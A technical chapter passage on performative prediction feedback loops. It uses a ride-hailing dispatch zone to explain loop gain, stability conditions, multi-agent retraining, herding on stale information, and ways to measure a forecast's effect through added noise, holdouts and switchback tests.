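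Zones can also affect one another, since a driver sent to one has to leave another. Suppose zones A and B each lose 100 requests an hour when dispatch moves nobody. Dispatch moves drivers towards the zone with the higher forecast, and each extra request in the forecast difference lowers losses there by 0.6 and raises them by 0.6 in the other zone. Each zone's own gain is −0.6, which would let its forecasts settle if the zones were independent. Because they are linked, forecasts that start at 110 for A and 90 for B produce records of 88 and 112, then 114.4 and 85.6. The difference grows from 20 to 24 to 28.8 and changes sign each time, so its gain is −1.2. For linked zones, Hardt's condition applies to the table of all the gains, including those between zones. Every eigenvalue of that table, which is the factor by which it multiplies a particular pattern of forecasts, must be smaller than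 1 in size.

The stable signal may itself change, for example with the seasons. Hardt shows that if the gains stay below a fixed limit smaller than 1, the effect of the starting forecast still fades. The retrained forecasts then follow the changing signal instead of settling, and if the signal repeats every year, the forecasts eventually do too. A forecast that keeps moving therefore doesn't prove that the loop is unstable.

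### Responses that build up over time

Brown and colleagues drop the assumption, made so far, that the same forecast always produces the same data. In their model, new data depend on both the current forecaster and the previous data, so the model can represent people who carry habits, losses or outdated information from one round to the next.

In their simplest example, the new outcome is 1 + εd + εθ, where d is the previous outcome and θ is the forecast. Retraining on squared error sets θ equal to d, so the two effects add up and the next forecast is 1 + 2εθ. It settles only if ε is below ½, although the original theorem would allow anything below 1. For models with many parameters, the general condition becomes

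ε(1 + β/γ) < 1.

The same can happen in the zone. Suppose the gain from dispatch is −0.7, and every ten requests lost in one round deter four people from making a request in the next. The next loss is then 100 − 0.7f − 0.4 × (the last loss). Since the forecast f equals the last loss, the combined gain is −1.1 and the swings grow. An engineer who measured only the immediate effect of sending drivers would find a gain of −0.7 and expect the swings to die out.

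A slow response can also calm a loop. In another of Brown and colleagues' examples, the new data are a mixture of the old data and the response to the latest model. If each makes up half, a loop with a gain of −1.2 becomes

f(next) = ½f + ½(100 − 1.2f) = 50 − 0.1f,

which settles almost at once, at the same 45.5 as before. The mixture does not rescue a gain of 1.1, which becomes 1.05 and still grows. Knowing that drivers take weeks to react is therefore not enough to tell whether the delay helps. It depends on the sign of the gain and on whether old effects persist in place of new ones or add to them.

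### Stable points that are hard to find

If predictions keep swinging with each retraining, an engineer could try to calculate the stable point and deploy it directly. For one zone, this takes a single division. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point exists however strongly the predictions influence the data, provided that the data respond without jumps, the loss is convex and continuous, and the parameters are bounded. Even then, finding the stable point may be impractical.

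*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when εβ/γ exceeds 1, computing even an approximate stable point is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Such problems always have a solution, but no known method finds it quickly in every case. Fast methods exist only if εβ/γ exceeds 1 by a very small amount compared with the accuracy required.

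Some of the hard cases resemble the zone example, with squared error and a linear response, but are hard because they have many parameters, each with a minimum and a maximum. The stable point would solve ordinary linear equations if there were no limits, but the calculation must also determine which parameters end up at a limit, and the number of possible combinations grows very fast with the number of parameters. A platform with hundreds of zones, each with a minimum of zero drivers and a fixed maximum, has this kind of problem.

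Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that learns only by deploying models and refitting them needs a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of parameters. These worst-case results do not show that the problem is hard for a typical city.

They also concern a single, fixed model. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction of social events is always possible with a reasonable amount of computation, regardless of how the predictions influence the data. This is compatible with the earlier results because his forecaster can choose at random among several models. He adds that such predictions are often undesirable.

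*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends this approach. The forecaster retrains on all past data instead of only the latest round, then picks at random from the models it has produced. With a suitable loss function, no single model would have done noticeably better than this mixture on the data the mixture generates, and any advantage shrinks with more rounds. The proof makes no assumption about how people respond, so it covers abrupt changes in behavior at a threshold.

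In the example that flips between 1 and 0, retraining on all past data, starting from a forecast of 0, gives forecasts of 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, and so on, which approach ½. But the outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1. In the zone, the forecast would settle near 50 lost requests, while dispatch kept sending 50 drivers in some rounds and none in others. The forecast would be right on average, but riders would hardly notice any improvement. Keeping all past data also slows the response to real changes, such as a new stadium.

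### What a real dispatch system breaks

Thresholds are the most obvious violation of the theorem's assumptions, and they are common wherever a prediction triggers a decision. Farina and Perdomo cite Wisconsin public schools, which offer help to students whose predicted score falls below a cutoff. Students' likelihood of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

The harm a jump does depends on its size. Dispatch can send only whole drivers, so its response always has jumps. In the zone with a gain of −0.5, if dispatch rounds the number of drivers down, the forecasts run 100, 50, 76, 62, 70, 66, 68, and then alternate between 66 and 68 forever. No stable point exists, but a swing of two requests is too small to matter. The rule that sends 50 drivers or none produces swings of 100.

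Capacity limits make the gain depend on the level of the forecast. The first driver sent to a crowded zone may serve two more riders an hour, while the fiftieth may serve none. Only the gain near a stable point matters for small disturbances there, so the loop can recover from them even if the gain elsewhere is large enough to cause swings. A large disturbance, such as a software fault that doubles the forecasts, could push the loop into that range.

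The forecaster often breaks the assumptions too. Farina and Perdomo point out that the two most common losses in machine learning, squared error and log loss, lack the required curvature once a model uses features, unless engineers add a penalty term. A single record constrains only one combination of the parameters and leaves the loss flat in the other directions. Hardt's formula avoids this problem for squared error by tracking the predictions rather than the parameters, but it requires a model flexible enough to fit the average outcome for every kind of record. Deep neural networks generally have non-convex losses, so the original theorem does not cover them.

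Finally, the platform has to know how strongly people respond. Brown and colleagues see no clear way to verify in practice that a fixed response exists, let alone how sensitive it is. They advise reading their guarantees as conditional, meaning that plain retraining is a reasonable method if the response is not too sensitive. For the zone, the platform can read a from the dispatch program's code, but it has to estimate b from the records because b depends on how many riders are waiting and what the drivers do.

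## What changes when several agents learn or follow the same forecast

In the zone example so far, the dispatch rule stays fixed while the forecaster retrains. But a dispatch program may learn from the same records as the forecaster, and a forecast shown on a heatmap may have hundreds of readers. Both change how the loop behaves, as does how old the forecast is when someone acts on it.

### A dispatcher that retrains too

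Suppose again that the zone loses 100 requests an hour when no extra drivers come, and that each extra driver serves two more riders. The forecaster fits the latest record, so its next forecast is 100 minus twice the number of drivers, d, that dispatch last sent. The dispatcher now refits as well. Given what drivers cost, its best plan is to send 0.4 drivers for each lost request in the last forecast. If both retrain at the same time, then

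f(next) = 100 − 2d

d(next) = 0.4f.

Starting from a forecast of 100 and no extra drivers, the forecasts run 100, 100, 20, 20, 84, 84, 33, 33, 74 and converge on 55.6, with about 22 drivers sent. Each value appears twice because the dispatcher needs one retraining to respond to the forecast and the forecaster needs another to respond to the drivers. The loop gain is still −0.8 (−2 × 0.4), but it takes effect only every second round. Closing 99% of the gap therefore takes 42 retrainings, compared with 21 when a fixed dispatch rule responds at once.

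### The reflexivity matrix

For two agents it is easy to follow a change round the loop by hand. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, give a method for any number of agents. Each agent has a best response, which is the model that fits best the data that everyone's current models produce. The reflexivity matrix Γ has a row and a column for every agent, and the entry in row i and column j limits how far agent i's best response can move when agent j changes its model by one unit:

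Γ(i, j) = (change in the slope of i's loss per unit change in j's model) / (curvature of i's loss).

The curvature is the γ of the single-model condition. For the forecaster and dispatcher, the matrix is:

| | One more lost request in the forecast | One more driver sent |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the best forecast | 0 | 2 |
| Shift in the best number of drivers | 0.4 | 0 |

The zeros mean that neither agent directly affects its own best response. Whether retraining settles depends on the matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue. Here it is √(2 × 0.4) ≈ 0.89.

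Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if the radius is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, a set of models that are each the best fit to the data they jointly produce. Repeated retraining reaches this equilibrium from any starting point, so this pair converges. With a single agent, the matrix has one entry and the condition reduces to the one Perdomo and colleagues proved.

An older test, from *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022), combines all the agents' sensitivities into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, and guarantees convergence if that number is below 1. For this pair it is √(2² + 0.4²), or about 2.04, so the test could not have certified the pair. The test limits how much a change can grow in a single round. Here a change can double in one round, because one extra driver moves the forecast by two requests. The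 test does not account for the next round, in which those two requests change the dispatcher's allocation by only 0.8 drivers.

The matrix method avoids this by measuring each agent's changes in its own unit. If 2.24 requests count as much as one driver, every step in either direction multiplies the change by 0.89. The older test would still fail with these units, giving about 1.26, because it adds up the two effects even though each reaches a different agent.

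The difference between the two tests grows with the number of agents. Mahrous and Di Pietro consider a ring in which each agent influences only the next one, with strength c. The spectral radius is c for a ring of any length, but the older number is c times the square root of the number of agents. Each test guarantees convergence when its number is below 1, so for nine agents the spectral radius test guarantees it for any c below 1 and the older test only for c below one third.

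The matrix Γ records the size of each effect but not its sign, so it cannot show when effects cancel. Suppose each of two agents raises its own next value by 0.6 per unit, the first raises the second's by 0.6, and the second lowers the first's by 0.6. The radius of Γ is 1.2, yet the pair settles because the actual effects shrink changes by a factor of about 0.85 per round. A radius above 1 is therefore a reason to look more closely, but it does not prove that the pair is unstable.

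The radius is also a poor guide to the first few rounds. In one of Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulations, 100 agents influenced one another in only one direction and the radius was just 0.5, yet the agents moved further from equilibrium before they converged. So if a disturbance on a platform grows for a round or two after a retraining, the system may still be stable.

### What can fail above the threshold

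If the dispatcher sent 0.6 drivers per lost request instead of 0.4, the radius would be √1.2, or about 1.10, and plain retraining would produce widening swings. A more sophisticated learning rule might still find the equilibrium, but Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no rule can do so in every such system.

The proof uses systems with a radius of 1 + ε in which the equilibrium lies at one of two points, depending on a hidden fact that the agents must infer from noisy data. As ε shrinks, the two points move further apart and the data become noisier. For up to 1/(2ε) rounds, no method can reliably identify the correct point, and each round in which the agents are nearer to the wrong one adds at least a fixed amount of error. With a radius of 1.01, this lasts 50 rounds, or more than four years of monthly retraining. The proof also covers an agent with access to everyone's data, so sharing information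 would not solve the problem.

This means only that some systems above the threshold must fail for a time. The construction includes noise to make learning hard, and a real platform may have much cleaner data. After enough rounds, agents may be able to work out the equilibrium and move there directly, even where plain retraining would diverge. It is not yet known which systems allow this.

A penalty can also bring a system back below the threshold. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest penalising an agent for moving away from a fixed reference model, which adds curvature to its loss and so shrinks the entries in its row of the matrix. If the penalty doubled the curvature of the dispatcher's loss, the entry of 0.6 would fall to 0.3 and the radius to about 0.77. The equilibrium would generally change too, because the dispatcher would be minimising a different loss.

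Farina and Perdomo avoid the threshold by extending their result on random mixtures of past models to several learners. Their example is competing navigation apps, whose recommendations jointly determine commute times. The proof is essentially the same as for one learner, and the result has the same drawback, which is that the traffic itself may keep fluctuating.

### Two platforms competing in one city

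Forecasters can influence one another just by serving the same people. Riders compare prices between apps, so the demand one platform records depends on what its rival charges. Narang and colleagues distinguish two outcomes of this competition, which correspond to the stable point and the performative optimum for a single forecaster. At a stable equilibrium, each firm ignores its own effect on the data. At a Nash equilibrium, each firm accounts for that effect, and none could do better by changing its model alone.

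A simulation of price competition between Uber and Lyft used data on rides at eleven locations in Boston. Each platform adjusted its prices around a nominal $10. Demand for a platform's rides at a location fell when it raised its own price and rose when its rival did. When the platforms repeatedly made small updates using fresh data, their prices converged to the stable equilibrium, as the theory predicts.

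The stable equilibrium achieved 83% of the best joint score, and the Nash equilibrium achieved 90%. The score is the two firms' combined revenue minus a small penalty for large price changes, so it does not measure effects on riders or drivers. When either firm ignored the effect of its rival's prices, both firms earned less than at the Nash equilibrium. When one firm ignored even the effect of its own prices, its more attentive rival earned more than it would have at the Nash equilibrium.

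Taking the competition into account was not good for riders, since most locations had higher prices and fewer rides. The extra revenue came from the higher prices. The size of all these effects depends on the assumption that a 50% price increase cuts demand by 75%, a rule of thumb the researchers used instead of estimating the response from rider behavior. The simulation shows that competing firms can settle into a stable pattern, but not that Uber and Lyft do.

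### From stability to chaos

The agents in the matrix theory jump straight to their best response at each retraining. Many real systems move in smaller steps, so their stability also depends on the step size. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several agents who predict the same outcome and push it away from their predictions, which makes the loop self-negating. L is the sum of the agents' influences. After each round, an agent shifts weight towards the features that would have reduced its error, and the learning rate η sets the size of the shift.

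For a given L, the agents converge to the stable point if the learning rate is small enough and certain technical conditions hold. If total influence is large enough for a fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic. A chaotic system follows a rule with no randomness, but its values never settle, and runs from slightly different starting points do not stay close. Piliouras and Yu prove that a form called Li–Yorke chaos occurs, in which runs from any two of an infinite set of starting points repeatedly come arbitrarily close and then separate.

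Their simulation uses a model with two features. It puts weight p on the first feature and the rest on the second, and the stable point is p = 0.7. Each round changes the weight to

p(next) = p / (p + (1 − p) × exp[20η(1 + L)(p − 0.7)]).

With η = 0.05 and L = 14, starting at p = 0.2 gives the sequence 0.20, 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47, 0.96, 0.34. The tenth value is 0.59, compared with 0.45 for a run that starts at 0.21. Piliouras and Yu also replaced the exact calculation with noisy estimates from samples of 10 or 100 records, and the behaviour remained chaotic.

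The loop gain helps show when agents stop settling. Close to the stable point at 0.7, each round multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L). At a learning rate of 0.05, this factor stays between −1 and 1, and the distance shrinks, as long as L is below about 8.5. If every agent has an influence of 1, eight agents can settle but nine cannot, even though each agent's learning rate is the same. Fourteen agents could settle if they all cut their learning rate to about 0.03.

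In slides on the work, Piliouras and Yu apply the result to traffic prediction, where an app's influence grows as more drivers follow it. An app that was stable with few users could therefore become unstable as it gains users, even if its code doesn't change. The proof covers only models with two features and assumes that all agents start from the same model and use the same learning rate, so it does not show how common chaos is in practice. Engineers still have reason to be cautious, because a chaotic forecast looks like noise on a chart, and they could easily conclude that demand has become less predictable.

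### Two hundred drivers and twenty places

The downstream agents may be hundreds of drivers using the same heatmap. Suppose 200 drivers see that a zone is short of 20 drivers. If they all follow the rule "go where there is a shortage", they all go, and the zone has 180 too many. This is herding, in which many agents make the same move because they read the same signal. Each driver's decision is reasonable given the map, but the map doesn't show what the other 199 are about to do.

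If each driver instead goes with probability 0.1, about 20 go. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(200 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 4,

so it will usually lie between 12 and 28. A central dispatcher could send exactly 20. The random rule needs no coordination, and its relative error shrinks as the numbers grow. With 2,000 drivers and a shortage of 200, the standard deviation is about 13, or 7% of the target instead of 21%.

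The calculation assumes that the drivers choose independently. If they all used one shared random number, the average would still be 20, but nine times out of ten nobody would go, and the tenth time all 200 would. Even a correlation of 0.05 between any two drivers' choices would raise the standard deviation of the number who go from 4 to 14. AI assistants built on the same model and reading the same map could easily make choices that are this correlated, which is why experiments with simulated AI drivers measure herding directly.

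The right probability also depends on how many drivers read the forecast. Suppose each reader's probability of going to the zone rises by half a percentage point for every missing driver in the forecast, so that it is 10% for a forecast shortage of 20. Suppose also that the zone is short of 20 drivers whenever nobody responds, and that the forecaster retrains on the shortage that remains after readers respond. The table shows the loop gain for different numbers of readers.

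| Readers | Drivers who go when the forecast is 20 | Gain | Forecast after repeated retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | −0.25 | Settles at 16 |
| 100 | 10 | −0.5 | Settles at 13.3 |
| 200 | 20 | −1 | Alternates between 20 and 0 |
| 400 | 40 | −2 | Alternates between 20 and 0, with 20 surplus drivers every other round |

The gain is proportional to the number of readers, so a platform that doubles the audience for its heatmap doubles the gain, even if each driver behaves as before. Randomising prevents herding within a round, but the swing from one retraining to the next still depends on the gain. In the row for 200 readers, sending enough drivers to fill the whole forecast shortage again gives a gain of −1, so the forecast never settles.

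### Followers who respond to one another

Drivers may also use a forecast to guess what other drivers will do. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, study this with a game in which a group avoids a loss only if enough members contribute, and contributing means giving something up. A public forecast predicts each member's action. Members who trust it contribute only if they expect the group to be exactly one contributor short without them.

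Suppose a group of ten needs at least five contributors, and each agent contributes only if the forecast lists exactly four others. A forecast that lists five contributors comes true, because each of the five sees four others and contributes, while the rest see that five is enough. If the forecast lists only four, each of those four sees three others, decides that the effort is hopeless and drops out, while the other six each see four and contribute. The forecaster then retrains and lists those six. Everyone now sees at least five others and stays out, so nobody contributes. The next forecast, of no contributors, is accurate and never changes.

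Every forecast other than exactly five ends this way. If ten coin flips determined the first forecast, the group would have about a one in four chance of success. Accuracy alone does not favour the outcome in which five people contribute, because both forecasts are equally correct. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that when everyone in a group affects everyone else, retraining for accuracy leads, with high probability, to the outcome with the lowest welfare. When people affect only their neighbours in a network, retraining may also end in a cycle.

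Members who always trust the forecast are an extreme case, so the model also lets trust depend on the forecaster's record. Each member compares how likely the forecast and their own expectation had made the actions they then saw. If trust starts at 0.5, and the forecast gave those actions a probability of 0.2 while the member's own expectation gave them 0.6, trust falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.25.

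When people trust a forecast less, fewer of them act on it, which weakens the loop. After a few bad evenings of following a heatmap, drivers may trust it less, and this could limit how many crowd into the same area. But once drivers ignore the map, its forecasts may become accurate again, which may restore their trust. Changing trust does produce oscillation in one of the networks that Góis and colleagues examine. Using a model of how members behave, they also trained a forecaster that raised welfare but lost some accuracy.

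### Acting on old information

Herding gets worse when the information is old, because agents keep responding to a shortage that others have already filled. Computer scientists know this problem from load balancing, which means sharing tasks among servers. Mitzenmacher's *How Useful is Old Information?* (2000) models tasks that choose a server using a board of queue lengths that is updated only occasionally. In ride-hailing, the tasks correspond to drivers, the servers to zones and the board to the heatmap.

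He compared three kinds of rule. A task can pick a server at random, look at two or three random servers and join the shortest queue among them, or join the shortest queue of all. Joining the shortest queue of all is best with current information, but with even slightly old information it did worse than choosing at random, especially when the servers were busy. Over a wide range of delays, looking at two servers beat the other rules, including looking at three. A purely random choice won only when the information on the board was very old. He found the same pattern with 100 servers and with eight.

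A calculation from his formulas shows why. Suppose 100 servers are busy 90% of the time, the board shows ten of them as idle, and it is updated once in the time a server takes to complete five average tasks.

| Rule | Tasks sent to each apparently idle server before the next update |
|---|---|
| Random server | 4.5 |
| Shorter of two queues | 8.6 |
| Shortest of three queues | 12.2 |
| Shortest queue of all | 45 |

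Each server can finish about five tasks in that time. Under the last rule, the ten servers that looked idle each receive 45, while the other 90 receive none. Checking two servers still sends extra tasks to the idle ones, but each receives at most twice the average rate, because it can receive a task only when it is one of the two checked. A driver's app could do something similar by showing each driver two random nearby zones instead of the whole map.

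The effect also depends on whether everyone's information is equally old. In another version of the model, each task is assigned using queue lengths from some time earlier. When that delay was the same for all tasks, the herd appeared again. When Mitzenmacher varied the delay at random between tasks but kept the same average, all the rules that use queue lengths did much better, because tasks arriving together no longer had the same information and a few had nearly current information. A heatmap that refreshes for every driver at the same moment, say every ten minutes, is the worst of these arrangements. Refreshing it at different times for different drivers would take little effort, though a model of servers can't show how much it would help drivers.

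Two more elaborate rules did better still when updates were rare. One starts with the servers that looked idle and adds busier ones as time passes, on the assumption that the idle ones have filled up. The other adds each new task to the board as soon as the task chooses a server. The second worked better, and the engineers of TranSend, a real system, used essentially the same method to stop the "rapid oscillations in queue lengths" they had noticed. For a ride-hailing platform, this rule would mean counting drivers already on their way to a zone as if they had arrived.

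### Which responses settle down

Each task in Mitzenmacher's model is assigned only once, but drivers on a road network can keep changing routes. *Adaptive Routing with Stale Information* (Fischer and Vöcking, 2005) analyses a large number of agents who reconsider their routes at random times, using travel times from a periodically updated board. If agents always switch to a route that looks faster, traffic oscillates, however often the board is updated. If their probability of switching depends on how much time they would save, and the updates are not too far apart, traffic converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could save time by switching.

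Both results can occur with just two identical roads. Suppose each road's travel time rises by 20 minutes as its share of traffic goes from 0% to 100%, and each driver reconsiders once an hour on average. Under the first rule, drivers on the road that looks slower switch whenever they reconsider, and they keep switching until the next update, even after the roads have become equal. If the board is updated hourly, the traffic eventually alternates between a split of 73% to 27% and the reverse. Updating every six minutes reduces the split to 52.5% and 47.5%. Frequent updates can make the oscillation too small to matter, though they never eliminate it.

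Now suppose a driver who reconsiders switches with a probability of 5% for each minute saved. Near an even split, each update multiplies the imbalance by

1 − csT,

where c is the switching probability per minute saved, s is the steepness of the travel times in minutes, and T is the time between updates in hours. Here cs is 0.05 × 20 = 1. With updates every half hour, the imbalance halves each time. With updates every three hours, the factor is −2, so the imbalance doubles and changes sides. The traffic settles if csT is less than 2.

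This agrees with Fischer and Vöcking, who say that oscillation is hard to avoid because of how steeply travel times rise with traffic and the maximum age of the information. If travel times rise twice as steeply, the information can be only half as old, unless drivers become half as ready to switch routes. A platform that cannot update its forecast faster can therefore still stabilize the loop by weakening drivers' response to the forecast, as damping does.

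Such rules work only if agents follow them. Scherrer, Legner and colleagues (2020), in *Incentivizing stable path selection in future Internet architectures*, point out that selfish agents may deviate from rules designed to prevent oscillation. The 200 drivers also have a reason to deviate. Suppose the zone offers enough fares for 20 drivers to earn $30 an hour each, while drivers elsewhere earn $20. If exactly 20 go, any driver who stayed behind could have earned more by going. This advantage disappears only when about 30 drivers share the zone's $600 an hour, since each then earns $20. Drivers acting in their own interest would therefore go with a probability of about 0.15 instead of 0.1, and an AI assistant that works for the driver rather than the platform would have the same reason to ignore the platform's rule.

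## Measuring the loop in a running system

A platform rarely knows its loop gain g in advance, so it has to estimate g while the system runs. Its ordinary records can be misleading.

### Why ordinary records mislead

Forecasts can look very accurate in a self-fulfilling loop. The forecaster that predicted 100 and 60 completed trips was exactly right, but 40 people in zone B went without a ride.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical medical example. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but their tumours respond best to radiotherapy. Without it, these patients die sooner, so the survival gap between patients with fast-growing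 and slow-growing tumours widens, and the model becomes better at telling the two groups apart.

A useful forecast can also look wrong if dispatch prevents the shortages it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, for decisions based on a single yes-or-no feature, a model is useless for making decisions if its predicted probabilities match the outcomes both before and after deployment, because acting on it changed nothing.

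Regression on past data can't always separate the effect of dispatch from the effect of weather either. Suppose the forecaster predicts 20 lost requests in a dry hour and 50 in a wet one, and the zone then loses exactly that many. If dispatch has no effect, rain adds 30 lost requests. If dispatch prevents 0.6 lost requests for each one predicted (g = −0.6), the zone would have lost 32 and 80 without it, so rain adds 48. Both explanations fit every record, because each kind of weather always comes with the same forecast.

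*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that this ambiguity arises whenever the forecast is a fixed function of the features, unless further assumptions hold. The paper also simulates what happens when an analyst ignores the ambiguity, using census data on income. A model was trained with the old forecast as an extra input, then used to predict outcomes under a new forecaster. This model did worse than one that left the old forecast out.

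They identify three situations in which past data are enough:

- **The forecasts contain randomness**, for example noise added to protect privacy. Identical hours then receive different forecasts, and the difference in their outcomes is the forecast's effect. The data cover only forecasts that the random part could have produced.
- **The forecast takes separate values**, such as "shortage" and "no shortage". Hours just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike, so a jump in lost requests at the cutoff measures the effect of the label. Applying the result far from the cutoff requires assuming that the effects of the forecast and the features simply add up.
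- **The forecaster is more complex than the process it predicts.** If rain raises lost requests in a straight line but the forecast curves upward with rainfall, any curve in the outcomes must come from people acting on the forecast. This is the riskiest option for a platform, since the same records cannot confirm that the direct effect of rain is a straight line.

In simulations with 200,000 records, each of these conditions let the model predict outcomes under the new forecaster about as well as a model trained on those outcomes. All three require the platform to store every forecast it issued, with its features and outcome. They also assume that the forecast for one record does not affect the outcome of another. This assumption fails when sending a driver to one zone takes that driver away from another.

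### Adding noise to the forecast

A platform can also create the randomness itself. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) proposes adding a small random number to each forecast before anyone acts on it, and storing that number. Nothing else in the system influences the number, so if later results rise or fall with it, the forecast must have caused the change. Wager and colleagues looked for the effect in the model's next prediction. For the zone, the platform can instead use the next recorded count of lost requests. The slope of that count against the added random number estimates g.

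The estimate's precision depends on the ratio of the two kinds of noise:

standard error of g ≈ (outcome noise / forecast noise) / √(number of zone-hours).

Suppose the added noise has a standard deviation of 5 requests, and other causes give lost requests a standard deviation of 20. With 400 zone-hours, the standard error of the estimated gain is (20/5)/√400 = 0.2. With 1,600, it is 0.1. If the true gain is −1.2, an estimate from 400 zone-hours would typically have a 95% interval from −1.6 to −0.8, which includes gains for both stable and unstable loops. With 1,600, the interval would typically run from about −1.4 to just below −1, which is enough to show that retraining will not settle.

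The formula assumes that zone-hours are independent. A storm that hits the whole city correlates their outcomes, so the platform would need more zone-hours. It can reduce the number needed by first subtracting from each outcome the lost requests it would expect given the original forecast. If this halves the outcome noise from 20 to 10, the platform needs only a quarter as many zone-hours.

The noise disrupts dispatch only modestly. If dispatch sends six drivers for every ten lost requests in the forecast, noise of 5 typically misplaces about three drivers. The method also requires no theory of how the feedback arises. That was its main attraction for engineers at the search engine where Wager and colleagues tried it. They were about to connect a classifier more closely with other predictive systems and worried that this would create loops.

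Their pilot, however, used artificial feedback rather than live feedback. They fit the classifier on half of about 100,000 historical data points and added feedback to the other half through half a dozen rules. With noise of 0.1 on the classifier's log-odds scale, the method recovered the approximate shape of that feedback, even though the rules deliberately broke its assumption that feedback depends only on the last prediction. But they had specified in advance where to expect a sudden jump, and a platform may not know that location.

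When zones are linked, the platform should add independent noise to each zone's forecast and estimate how each zone's losses respond to the noise in all the forecasts. In the earlier example, comparing zone A's losses only with the noise in A's forecast would give A's own gain of −0.6 and make the loop look stable, even though the difference between the zones had a gain of −1.2.

### Assigning forecasts at random

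If the question is only whether a loop exists, a platform can replace the forecast altogether. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign one of two predictions by coin flip and test whether the outcomes differ. This can be done before anyone has trained a forecaster. They give a formula for the number of cases needed in each group:

N = 3.84 × [2(p + q) − (p + q)²] / [2(p − q)²],

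where p and q are the shares of cases with the outcome under each prediction, and 3.84 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level.

Suppose 30% of ride requests are lost when dispatch receives the prediction "no shortage" and 20% when it receives "shortage". The formula gives 144 requests per group. If the shares are 30% and 28%, it gives about 3,950 per group. Both numbers are too low for planning because, at these sizes, the average result only just reaches significance, so a test would miss a real effect of the assumed size about half the time. Detecting the effect 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many requests.

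Gower-Winter and Krempl call effects too small to detect with a given sample "regions of indistinguishability". They found such a region in data from the Japanese fashion site ZOZOTOWN, which had shown some recommended items in random positions. Treating position as the prediction and clicks as the outcome, they found an effect in the full data for men's clothing but not for women's. When they drew samples of 100,000 from the men's data, the test detected the effect only 52% of the time. Failing to find a loop is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Opposite effects in two groups of riders could also cancel out in the total.

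### Letting the downstream agent ignore the forecast

A holdout is a set of cases in which the downstream agent acts as if there were no forecast. Suppose the current forecast for a zone is 40 lost requests. In ordinary hours dispatch follows it and the zone loses 52 requests, while in randomly chosen holdout hours dispatch sends no extra drivers and the zone loses 100. Then

g = (52 − 100)/40 = −1.2.

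With outcome noise of 20, 25 holdout hours give a standard error of about 0.1 if there are plenty of ordinary hours to compare them with. The noise method needed 1,600 hours because it typically changed the forecast by only 5 requests, while the holdout in effect changes it by 40. But the system loses 48 extra requests in each holdout hour, or 1,200 in total.

A holdout measures the average effect of all the drivers sent, while adding noise measures the effect of sending slightly more or fewer than now. If the last drivers sent serve fewer riders than the first, a holdout overstates the gain near the current forecast, the gain that matters for small disturbances.

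Medical researchers proposed holdouts mainly to obtain retraining data that the model has not influenced. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, study how many patients to include. If there are too few, the updated risk score is poor for everyone, and if there are too many, more patients than necessary go without care guided by the score. They demonstrate methods for choosing the size of the holdout, using a risk score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, examine the ethics of withholding scores from patients and the statistical problems created by different ways of choosing those patients. A missed ride is usually less serious than a withheld risk score, but a ride platform should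 still rotate its holdout so that one neighbourhood doesn't get all the bad service.

### Switching a whole city on and off

Comparing zones that follow the forecast with held-out zones can give a badly wrong estimate of the forecast's effect. Suppose dispatch follows the forecast in zone A but ignores it in zone B, and moves 20 drivers from B to A. If each driver serves one rider, A gains 20 rides and B loses 20. The comparison shows a benefit of 40 rides, although the city's total hasn't changed.

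A switchback test avoids this by giving the whole city the same treatment at any one time. Dispatch uses the forecast for one block of time, then runs without it for another. Marketplaces often use such tests because drivers, riders and sellers affect one another. An outage can occasionally create the same comparison without a planned test, as one did with Uber's heatmap.

*Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (Hu, 2026) uses a ride-hailing example to explain why the switching schedule matters. If a platform switches every hour, 8 to 9 a.m. gets the same treatment every day, so the test can mistake the morning rush for an effect of the treatment. A common solution is to flip a coin to choose the treatment for each block of time.

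The other difficulty is carryover. Drivers sent to new zones because of the forecast at 8:50 are still there at 9:00, when dispatch stops using it. The analyst can discard the period after each switch, but this wastes data. If carryover lasts as long as one block, Hu's formulas imply that a coin-flip schedule leaves only half the time usable.

Hu proposes runs of random length instead. After each switch, the chance of switching back stays low until the carryover has passed, then becomes much higher. In a long experiment, this reduces the mean squared error by at least 32% compared with coin flips. That figure applies to the least favourable pattern of outcomes, so the reduction on a real platform may be larger or smaller.

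The experimenter still has to know how long carryover lasts. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) provides a test that can rule out durations that are too short, but not ones that are too long, assuming that people do not react to switches in advance. *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) concludes that switchbacks are a poor way to measure effects on people such as job posters and content creators, whose behaviour persists and whose results take days to appear. On a ride-hailing platform, an hourly switchback could measure how many riders the repositioned drivers serve, but not how many stop opening the app after months of poor service.

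### When both sides of a test train the same model

A platform may compare two forecasters by giving each half the city or half the time. If both retrain on the combined records, each learns from data that the other's predictions influenced.

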